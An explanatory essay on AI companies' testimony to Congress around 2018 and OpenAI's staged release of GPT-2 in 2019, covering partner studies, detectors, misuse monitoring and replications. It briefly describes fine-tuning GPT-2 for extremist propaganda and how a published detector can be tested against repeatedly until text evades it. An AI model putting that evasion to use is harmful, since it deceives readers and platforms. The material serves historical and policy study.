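# AI Developers' Publication Norms and Policy Engagement Around 2019

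## How legislators learned about AI from companies in the late 2010s

Publication norms are researchers' shared expectations about what to publish, when, and with what precautions. Policy engagement is a company's work to inform public officials and influence the rules they write. The two overlapped for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) around 2019. That year OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory later known for ChatGPT, released a text-writing system called GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. Meanwhile, employees of OpenAI and other companies were explaining such systems to the US Congress. Congress had few technical experts of its own, so its members relied heavily on employees of the companies that made the technology.

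A policy director is responsible for a company's dealings with government and its public positions on law and regulation. The title varies, and Jack Clark did the job at OpenAI in 2018 as "strategy and communications director". His work went well beyond meeting legislators. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) lists a weekly newsletter on AI research with more than ten thousand readers, a role in the AI Index (a Stanford-linked project that tracks progress in the field) and a seat on a think tank's task force on AI and national security. Companies sometimes send someone other than the policy director to testify. Hoffman, a lawyer at Intel and its privacy chief, announced in *Changing the AI Policy Game Requires Changing the Rules*, a post on the company's policy blog, that a vice president from the AI products group would testify at a hearing in February 2018.

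### Hearings, lobbying and promises

Committees gather information early in policymaking mainly through hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service guide *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. Committee staff usually phone a witness first, and the chair follows with a formal letter. The minority party may call witnesses of its own. Most people accept because they see a valuable chance to publicize their views, wrote Thomas Carr, an analyst at the service. The witness generally files written testimony in advance and gives a brief oral summary at the hearing, as Davis (2008) explained in *House Committee Hearings*. Each member gets five minutes to question each witness. Afterwards, staff may draft further "questions for the record," which the witness answers in writing.

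The written parts of a hearing can contain important details that the spoken testimony leaves out. When Clark appeared before a House subcommittee on 18 April 2018, he used part of his five minutes to urge the government to measure AI, but he named the agency he thought should do it only in his written testimony. With that testimony he filed a disclosure form, which House rules require of witnesses from outside government. It covered whom he represented, related federal grants and contracts, and related payments from foreign governments. It had no question about what his employer stood to gain from the policies he proposed.

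Testimony to a committee does not count as lobbying under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires organizations to register employees who repeatedly contact officials on their behalf and spend at least a fifth of their time on lobbying. The Act also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information. Anyone can read the testimony, but the lobbying register lists topics and sums of money without recording what lobbyists said.

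A company can also offer government a promise, which differs from a standard or a law. If a fitness band maker pledges not to sell its customers' readings, it has made a voluntary commitment. No law requires the pledge and no regulator can enforce it as such, though the Federal Trade Commission may enforce the law on deception if a broken pledge deceived consumers. If the makers agree on common rules, they have a standard. Gary Shapiro, the head of a consumer technology trade association, described such an agreement in the transcript of Clark's hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018). He said his members had settled on clear notices, an opt-out and no sale of data without permission, and that the Obama administration had then left the matter alone because the industry was regulating itself. A statute, such as the federal health privacy law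 HIPAA, binds everyone it covers, and a public body or a court enforces it.

At the same hearing, Representative Darrell Issa raised the idea of limiting the liability of companies that follow agreed best practices, which would give an industry's own rules legal weight. Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard and the only academic on the panel, would accept this only for practices that really protected privacy and security. He worried that everyone would settle on practices that were nowhere near the best and think the work was done.

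### Congress without its own experts

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment used to study such questions. By Clark's count, it produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995, when a new Republican majority defunded it while cutting Congress's own budget. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, did some technology assessments afterward but did not set up a dedicated science and technology team until January 2019.

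Will Hurd, the Texas Republican who chaired the April 2018 hearing, said that many colleagues in both chambers were unfamiliar with things as basic as social media. When he asked people around the Capitol what AI was, he said, many named film characters. "You all are helping to educate us," he told the witnesses. Six members attended the 95-minute hearing, and four asked questions.

GAO had published an assessment of AI a month earlier, based partly on a two-day forum of 21 experts from business, universities, government and nonprofits. Clark wrote that he had taken part in the study. Even Congress's own agency therefore drew on company staff, but GAO chose the mix of experts and wrote the report, so legislators were not hearing from one company at a time.

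An exchange from the summer of 2018 illustrates legislators' dependence on companies. After a House Science hearing that June, Representative Neal Dunn asked two witnesses in writing whether anyone could guarantee against psychopathic AIs such as Norman, an experiment at MIT. Their replies are in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018). GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, answered that his office's assessment had not explicitly addressed the issue and referred Dunn to its passages on ethics. Only Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Dunn what Norman was, and he explained it well. He wrote that the researchers had deliberately trained Norman on frightening images to show how training data shape a system, and that nobody should take it as a sign that such traits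 emerge by themselves.

### Legislative subsidy and regulatory capture

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, a 2006 political science article by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, offers a charitable model of this kind of help. It argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds. Legislators have more causes than they have time and staff to pursue, so when an interest group supplies free research, political intelligence and drafting for one of those causes, they do more work on it. Giving the same help to an opponent would only produce more opposition. On this account, the effect of advice shows up in the hearings legislators hold and the bills they write, rather than in changed positions. This help still biases legislators' attention, because causes that no group can afford to subsidize get less of it.

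A more pessimistic model is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of this idea in 1971, arguing that industries commonly seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for instance to keep out rivals. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. Officials who learn about an industry only from its companies may come to see its problems as the companies do and never hear of options the companies would rather not discuss. There was no AI regulator to capture in 2018, so the risk was that companies' accounts would lead Congress to write no law, or one that suited the companies.

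Education and capture look alike from the public gallery, because in both a company employee explains something and a legislator is grateful. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on capture, set a demanding standard for proving it. They required a defensible idea of the public interest, a shift of policy away from it, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. Such proof is rarely available for a hearing, but weaker signs are. It counts in a witness's favour if people with no stake in the company gave the same advice, if outsiders could check the facts, or if following the advice would have gone against the company's interests. It counts against the witness if legislators had no second source, or if the company's wording appeared in a law that spared it a burden. Timing also matters, because a company cannot have caused what a legislature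 was already going to do.

### What companies told Congress, 2016 to 2018

On 30 November 2016, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz held what Route Fifty (2016) reported as Congress's first hearing on AI. Steve Chien, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was the only one of the four witnesses for whom the hearing papers showed no tie to a technology company. Eric Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced himself as the director of a Microsoft laboratory and co-chair of the new Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded. Andrew Moore (2016) was a university dean and a former Google vice president. Brockman, the fourth witness, asked in *Statement of Greg Brockman* for more money for basic research, for public contests and measurements of progress, and for regular talks between industry and government.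 He suggested that laboratories could use such talks to find out what they should monitor in their own work on the government's behalf.

OpenAI's message had become sharper by April 2018, when Clark told Hurd's subcommittee that "existing regulatory tools are and will be insufficient" because the technology was developing too quickly. He wanted norms instead, a shared sense among developers of what is right and wrong to do with AI, including norms about publication. He left room for law in his written testimony, where he wrote that conventions the community had already settled on could become "templates for law" and make later regulation easier. But he also hoped that norms would spare everyone "reactive regulation", and developers would play a large part in writing those norms. His best evidence that norms work was that operators had usually adjusted their AI systems after researchers exposed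 biases in them. This is a fair example, but the fix was fairly easy.

Issa asked whether AI needed export controls like those on satellites and nuclear technology. Clark thought such controls did not really apply, since AI runs on consumer hardware and uses mathematics people can learn in high school. Two months later, Brockman told a different committee that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every three and a half months. Both statements can be true, but Brockman's figures show a gap in Clark's argument. Nobody on Issa's panel pointed out that a system that needs exceptional amounts of hardware gives a government something physical to count and perhaps to control.

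Clark asked for more funded doctoral places and for worker retraining. Berkeley received 474 applications for AI doctorates in 2011 and admitted 13 students; in 2018 it received 2,229 and admitted 46. He also proposed a single agency to lead on measurement, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and mostly voluntary standards, and suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment.

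The advice to measure AI shows signs of good faith. Buchanan endorsed it and applied it to the companies, saying he would like to measure how they store, secure and process Americans' data. Clark complained that makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. He also warned the subcommittee against relying on witnesses like himself, however well-meaning, and said the surest way to a correct view was to learn about the subject directly. A company trying to keep legislators dependent on it would be unlikely to recommend that. Still, measuring AI would have placed little burden on OpenAI, and a company that wanted to delay rules could also call for better data.

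How much weight listeners gave all this probably depended on what kind of organization they thought OpenAI was. FedScoop's *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI’s ethical challenges*, a trade report of the hearing, called OpenAI a think tank. MeriTalk, another trade outlet, wrote that government had turned to "key industry figures". The second description is closer, because OpenAI was building AI systems, not just studying other people's, and would be subject to rules on them. FedScoop's mistake is understandable, since OpenAI was then a nonprofit and had co-written a well-known report on malicious uses of AI.

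The subcommittee's leaders published their conclusions that September in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They quoted the misuse report, named NIST as a potential key player, praised the AI Index and recommended prize competitions. They also wanted a widely agreed standard for measuring safety and security before any new regulation, and wrote approvingly of the government's light regulation of the early internet. Much of this matches what Clark had asked for, but it also matches what others wanted. Shapiro had argued for light-touch regulation and liked the idea of measurement, and the staff had met experts outside the hearings. The subsidy model fits at least as well as capture does, since Hurd and Kelly were already working on AI and the witnesses gave them material.

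The House Science hearing on 26 June 2018 was unusual because members heard forecasts from both a company and Congress's own expert. The forecasts concerned artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Persons, Congress's expert, said it was unlikely for decades, if it came at all. OpenAI's Brockman said the growth in computation made it impossible to rule out an earlier arrival. When Representative Daniel Lipinski asked about the disagreement, Brockman argued from measured trends, while Persons said human intelligence was hard to mimic or even define. Brockman's main evidence, the computation trend and the study behind it, came from OpenAI.

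Brockman's interest was more apparent in other answers. He said existing agencies were well placed when asked whether AI needed a new one. In a written answer about who should do research towards general intelligence, he favoured less conventional institutions that combine large resources with nimbleness and are "structurally aligned with the interests of humanity", and he offered OpenAI as an example of both. Persons answered the same question by saying that government, industry and universities all had a role.

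OpenAI's position on publication had changed considerably in eighteen months. In 2016 Brockman told senators that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover". He presented this as a source of American strength, saying that openness sped up research and attracted the best scientists. In the charter it adopted in April 2018, which Clark attached to his testimony, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future. At the June hearing Representative Debbie Lesko asked who was guarding AI research against espionage. Brockman replied that the field usually shared its core research widely, and that developers were only beginning to discuss which results might be too powerful to release. He said it was "kind of up to each company" for now. Persons commented briefly on intellectual property, and Lesko yielded back her time.

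## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it currently published most of its AI research, but that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. On 14 February 2019, the company quoted this sentence to explain why it was holding back most of a new system, GPT-2. The charter has no test for telling which results are too dangerous to publish.

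GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts text. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model. Given the opening of a news story or a product review, GPT-2 could continue it in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more.

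OpenAI was fairly frank about GPT-2's limits in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Getting a good sample took a few tries, and the company had picked the published samples by hand. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical ones. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

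OpenAI feared that people would use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would let them do it more cheaply and on a larger scale. It therefore published a technical paper, the smallest of four versions of the model, and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the full model, but said that fewer would do so at first, which would give the field time to talk. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

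Two of the announcement's seven authors, Clark and Miles Brundage, worked on policy. Alongside the research results, the announcement repeated the advice Clark had given Congress the year before, that governments should measure AI's progress, and suggested in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misusing such systems.

### Four releases in nine months

| 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
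|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First edition of a report on the release, a model contract for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, updated report |

OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions.

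OpenAI began to speak of "staged release" only in May. In February it had promised no further versions, only another public discussion of its strategy in six months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, described the February release as the first step of a staged process. MIT Technology Review's August story, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), reported that OpenAI revised its stance in May, which fits the February announcement better. OpenAI was designing its experiment while running it, and it never specified in advance what result would stop the next release. It came closest in August, when it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans.

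OpenAI's reasons for releasing larger versions changed over time. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train something similar. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and had seen the smaller versions used for beneficial purposes such as completing code and correcting grammar. The full model came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Other developers had by then released larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, the staged release served more as practice than as a way to restrict access to GPT-2.

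### The research partners and their contract

Between releases, four outside institutions studied versions of GPT-2 that were not yet public. Cornell University tested how readily people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on ways to test it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect its output after further training on a specialized subject.

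A partner received the model under a non-commercial contract, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both. The contract limited the partner to approved research uses and barred it from passing the model on. The partner had to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and a written report at the end. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The contract tightly capped OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

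These terms gave the company a veto over research on its own product. The published summary of the contract mentions no outside arbiter to decide what counted as a safety ground. OpenAI did publish findings that were awkward for it, including Middlebury's, so there is no sign that it used the veto to look good. Still, any legislator who read the partners' results was relying on researchers whom OpenAI had chosen and whose manuscripts it had the right to approve. The arrangement was also slow. Solaiman and colleagues reported extensive negotiations and concluded that no standard contract would fit every case. They suggested vetting researchers once, then giving them access to several models on the same terms.

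### How far readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the study that OpenAI relied on most. They gave each of the three larger versions the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations from each, and kept the three or four most readable. Elsewhere in the same report, Solaiman and colleagues say the selection was the best two or three of 25. Readers judged the selected articles from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real articles. In August OpenAI had quoted figures from one group of readers with a wider gap, 72% for synthetic articles against 83% for real ones.

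In this design, a person discarded at least four-fifths of GPT-2's output and kept the best. That is a fair test of a small, careful propaganda operation, but it provides little evidence about the mass production OpenAI had said it feared, where nobody reads the output before posting it.

Kreps and McCain's follow-up, dated October 2019, tested stories without a human editor choosing among them. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. Two hundred people per version, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for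 the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. Only the smallest version's score differed significantly from the others.

The full model's advantage was mostly in its best stories. Of the 200 people who read its stories, 19 gave top marks on all three ratings, compared with 14 for the next smaller version. Many respondents said they could not follow the story's logic, and one complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but no respondent wrote that a machine might be the author. Others noticed errors but excused them because the story sounded plausible.

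OpenAI treated the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. This reasoning is sensible but limited, because it measures the added risk against what OpenAI itself had released in August. That earlier release accounted for the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72. A developer who always compares the next version with the last can reach a dangerous system through a series of small steps. The study also used only one news story, and its readers were more female, more Democratic and better educated than the US population. It tested the versions one after another, so some of the difference between them could come from changes in who answered the survey.

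### Detecting synthetic text by machine

Software that could reliably detect GPT-2's writing would let websites filter it, which would reduce the danger. OpenAI's first detector was deliberately simple. It counted words and pairs of words and learned which counts were typical of the model. On an even mix of human and synthetic text, where guessing would score 50%, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest, as text from bigger models was harder to detect. Accuracy also depended heavily on how GPT-2 chose its words. When the model could pick only from the 40 likeliest next words, which makes its prose more predictable and uniform, the same detector scored between 93% and 97%.

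For the November release, OpenAI built a better detector of GPT-2's text by further training (fine-tuning) RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text rather than generating it. The detector recognized the full model's text with about 95% accuracy on long passages. Accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts. A detector trained on text produced with one method of choosing words sometimes did no better than chance on text produced with another, although training on more varied output largely fixed this.

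An accuracy of 95% is poor for policing a website. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments, 100 of them from GPT-2, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 synthetic comments and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so about five of every six flagged comments are human. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% or more, and in November it wrote that its new detector was not good enough to use alone. It recommended adding human judgment and metadata, such as how fast an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address. It also acknowledged that publishing the detector would let people test their own output against it until it evaded detection.

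### Looking for misuse

Middlebury's researchers tested whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 for propaganda. They fine-tuned four versions of it, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, and generated about 50 passages from each by prompting it to name the greatest danger facing the world. The output quickly took on the vocabulary of each ideology, and a statistical program could largely separate the four models' passages. The output sometimes strayed from the ideology, however. One passage from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because a manifesto in the training data had quoted its opponents' arguments to rebut them.

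Adapting the model was therefore easy, at least for researchers, but counting characteristic words does not show whether the results would persuade anyone. Middlebury also tested an existing detector based on Grover, a similar language model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In a small sample, it missed most of the fine-tuned text but rarely mistook human writing for a machine's. The researchers thought such a detector could still be of some use, because flagging even one or two per cent of an account's posts would give investigators grounds for suspicion.

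OpenAI watched public websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It sorted potential abusers into three tiers: people with few skills, people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. It found people discussing misuse, but very few explicit plans and no code. Most of these people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention to the February announcement had prompted the discussion.

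This method can track amateurs who talk openly about what they are doing, but it is nearly useless for tracking intelligence agencies. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that state-level groups were the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse and the hardest to observe. OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but its report gives no details of what they did.

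### Two student replications

OpenAI's delay could work only as long as no one else built and published the same model. In mid-2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model and would release it on 1 July. He published a long argument for doing so and invited anyone to change his mind. He estimated that the project took around 200 hours and cost 600 to 800 euros, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes him at length. Google provided the heavy computing for free through a research programme that did not ask him for formal qualifications.

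Clark and two of GPT-2's developers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with Leahy for about an hour. Clark told him about the model's possible dangers and about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy came away respecting them but still inclined to publish. A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, changed his mind. Leahy now thought that GPT-2 mattered less than the habits researchers were forming. He believed that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns, even mistaken ones. A listing of posts by Leahy dates his decision to 13 June 2019, the day of a House hearing on deepfakes at which Clark testified.

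Leahy gave up less than it seemed by withholding his model. In an *Addendum* the same day, he reported that it was far weaker than the original. On a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had published. Commenters on LessWrong called his decision symbolic. Leahy accepted part of this, but he thought he knew how to fix the model and that others could use it as a shortcut to a stronger one. He still stood by most of his original argument for publishing. He later co-founded EleutherAI, which publishes language models. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model?* cites his writing to support the view that delaying release does not solve the problem.

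Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 by the end of August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2* reported results similar to GPT-2's on most of its tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and their colleagues started from the published code for Grover and had to guess at some details of OpenAI's data. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. They said that neither student had worked on language modelling before, and argued that if two newcomers could replicate the model, many others could too. They also argued that the public might as well have the model, because such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generate.

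The two cases show how patchy coordination was. OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately after he announced a release date, but Gokaslan and his colleagues wrote that they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed. OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how far other groups had got with their replications. The computing for both copies came from another company, which had no part in OpenAI's decision about its own model.

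### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many academics suspected a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, summed up their complaint that GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of an existing model and that secrecy made it sound special. The suspicion had some basis. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recalled that OpenAI had given selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration of a model that academics could not examine. The announcement also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. But OpenAI had written in its charter ten months earlier that it expected to publish less, and Leahy, who had every reason to be suspicious, came to believe that the company had debated the release at length internally. OpenAI probably wanted publicity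 and was also sincerely worried.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest that critics in February could not fully see. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*. Press descriptions of OpenAI varied, with MIT Technology Review calling it a for-profit in August and The Next Web calling it a nonprofit in November. The commercial interest does not explain the staged release of GPT-2 very well. A company that plans to sell access to its models has a reason to stop giving them away, but OpenAI eventually gave GPT-2 away.

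Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, disagreed with his colleagues about the hype. He wrote that engineers might find nothing new in GPT-2, but that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned, and that showing people something is possible is often the most important step. He estimated that a copy would cost about $50,000 in computing, or twice that with trial and error. The Brown students' figure six months later matched his lower estimate. Howard saw arguments for and against the delay and did not settle the question. The delay would give the public at least a couple of months to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software maker before they disclose a flaw. But it would not stop a foreign government with $100,000 to spend on an election, and it would deprive small organizations of a tool for defending themselves.

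Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued for full release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He held that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. He thought this was why Photoshop did so much less harm than people had feared. On this view, secrecy is the wrong defence against fake text, and a widely available GPT-2 would have taught the public to be sceptical. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because knowing that photographs can be faked helps a person doubt one striking picture, whereas OpenAI was worried about thousands of dull comments that nobody stops to examine. Zhang also had to correct his article because he had judged GPT-2's unselected output from the wrong page. The output on the right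 page was much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen examples. His practical proposal was only that OpenAI set a release date if it really thought the model dangerous, but OpenAI never set one.

Withholding the full model also made the research harder to check. Other scientists could test OpenAI's claims only on the smaller versions, the sample outputs it released in May, or copies they built themselves. When Clark discussed synthetic text with a House committee that June, few experts outside OpenAI and its partners could have run the full model to check what he said.

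By August some critics thought the replications had made the staged release pointless. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on defences more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that the work was too easy to replicate for a staged release to do much good, but thought it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had also released Grover in stages, liked the gradual approach but questioned the publicity around it. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI was the most favourable, calling it "a useful experiment". OpenAI was a member of the Partnership and was working with it on publication norms.

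Clark answered in the same article that the purpose was to set a precedent. If researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, he said, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and AI had hardly any, so OpenAI was making some. This is a good argument for practicing early, while mistakes do little harm, and it holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. It is also hard to refute, because almost any outcome counts as a useful lesson. In February, OpenAI had mentioned the value of a case study, but it gave fear of misuse as its reason for holding the model back, and that was what the public heard. If a company warns about a system that turns out to be harmless, people may be less willing to believe its next warning.

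The argument was more popular with people who worked on policy than with researchers. According to a review of the year from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers saw the staged release as a bid for attention and an attack on openness. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start forming norms, even if they did not consider this model especially risky. The people most likely to advise governments were therefore also the most likely to think well of OpenAI.

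### Why so little misuse appeared

One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model was that there had been little misuse. But this could be because the delay worked or because the threat was always small. Looking at OpenAI's three tiers separately helps a little in telling these explanations apart.

Amateurs could download the 124-million-parameter version from February and the 355-million-parameter version from May. They seem to have talked about misusing these models but not done it, so lack of access to the larger versions was probably not what stopped them, and the threat from amateurs looks small. The delay made almost no difference to states, because a government that wanted a model like GPT-2 could have trained one for the price of a few cars. OpenAI would have been unlikely to notice, so its monitoring is not evidence either way about misuse by states.

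Withholding the model could plausibly have slowed down only the middle tier, people who could program but lacked the money or patience to train a large model. OpenAI saw hobbyists build programs that posted GPT-2's text on Reddit and Discord, but judged that turning such tools into a working spam operation would take time. Testing the effect of the delay would have required tracking abuse by this tier after August, when the Brown copy became public, and again after the final release in November. A jump in abuse would have suggested that the delay had been preventing some of it. The report came out with the final release, too early to include what happened afterward.

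Later evidence suggests the threat was small, though most of it comes from OpenAI and its former staff. After two years of selling access to stronger models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the anxiety about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but said it had led to the company's current practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them. Clark, who had since moved to the rival developer Anthropic, looked back with some irony in *Import AI 375* (2024) on the "very confident claims" he and his colleagues had made. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark wrote that people who forecast AI's harms have a poor record of predicting their timing, extent and severity. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses such forecasts to justify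 policy now. Willison noted that training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 by then.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the GPT-2 decision to an outdated belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap, which had led the company to treat early systems with "outsized caution". Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, replied that this belief had played no part. He said the company had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, as it now claimed to do, and that many security experts had thanked it at the time. He objected most to the burden of proof he saw in the new account, under which a developer should keep releasing systems unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He has a point that caution can be reasonable even when the danger doesn't appear, since OpenAI had to decide in February without knowing what it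 would learn by November. But he was also defending a decision he had helped make.

OpenAI did not repeat the full procedure with its next models. From June 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an online interface. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not release another language model with downloadable weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a model independently, until August 2025. An interface lets a company watch for abuse and cut off abusers, which it cannot do once people have their own copies. It also lets the company charge for every use.

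## Attempts to turn one company's release choice into a shared norm

A laboratory that delays publication achieves little if another soon publishes the same thing, so OpenAI needed other developers to share some of its caution. Within a month of announcing GPT-2, it was discussing this with the industry-founded Partnership on AI. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes a dinner the two organizations co-hosted in early March 2019, at which guests played the review panels of an imaginary company. Each panel had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model for an invented breakthrough, such as a system for generating video or finding security holes in software.

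The exercise suggested that a review could rarely keep a result secret for good, because other laboratories might reach the same result within months or years. It seemed more realistic to ask what defences people could build during a delay. Many guests also thought it was easier to steer a project during its design than to contain the finished result.

In a short survey of 20 researchers afterwards, some wanted openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions should follow common rules rather than each organization's own. This was a weak basis for a norm, because Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific and researchers who agree on the need for common rules may still want opposite ones.

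OpenAI and the Partnership began a formal project on publication norms in June. By November, some member companies were testing processes based on it, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Salesforce used one when it decided to publish CTRL, a language model that users could steer with special codes. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon consulted a Partnership committee on the design of a contest to detect deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen.

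### Developers who followed OpenAI's example

The law professor Rebecca Crootof described OpenAI as a "norm entrepreneur", meaning that it promoted a new standard of behaviour by example. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) lists several developers who followed its example. The makers of Grover, a model designed to write fake news, at first gave its larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. The start-up AI21 Labs published a model with 345 million parameters, reasoning that GPT-2 and Grover were already public at that size.

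Under AI21's reasoning, the leading developers' latest releases set the limit for its own. That limit rises whenever a leader publishes something larger, so it gives followers no independent reason to hold back.

CTRL is weaker evidence of caution. Salesforce published the full model immediately, along with an analysis of its possible social effects. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticized OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he released CTRL, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason to let everyone study them. The release provides no evidence that the Partnership's process restrained anyone, though it doesn't show that the process was a sham either, since a good review process should often end in publication.

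### Choices between publishing and withholding

Much of the early argument treated release as a yes-or-no decision. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) divided it into what to release, when, and to whom. Researchers could publish an idea without the code, or code without a trained model. They could set a release date in advance, or wait for an event such as someone else's replication. They could also give access only to people they had vetted.

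The right release choice depends partly on who might misuse the work. A finished program helps people with few skills, while code or a trained model helps those with some technical ability. Publicity alone can give criminals ideas. Precautions against one danger can worsen another. For example, a public warning about voice cloning may push telephone companies to build defences, but it also advertises the technique to fraudsters. OpenAI had faced this problem when it announced GPT-2.

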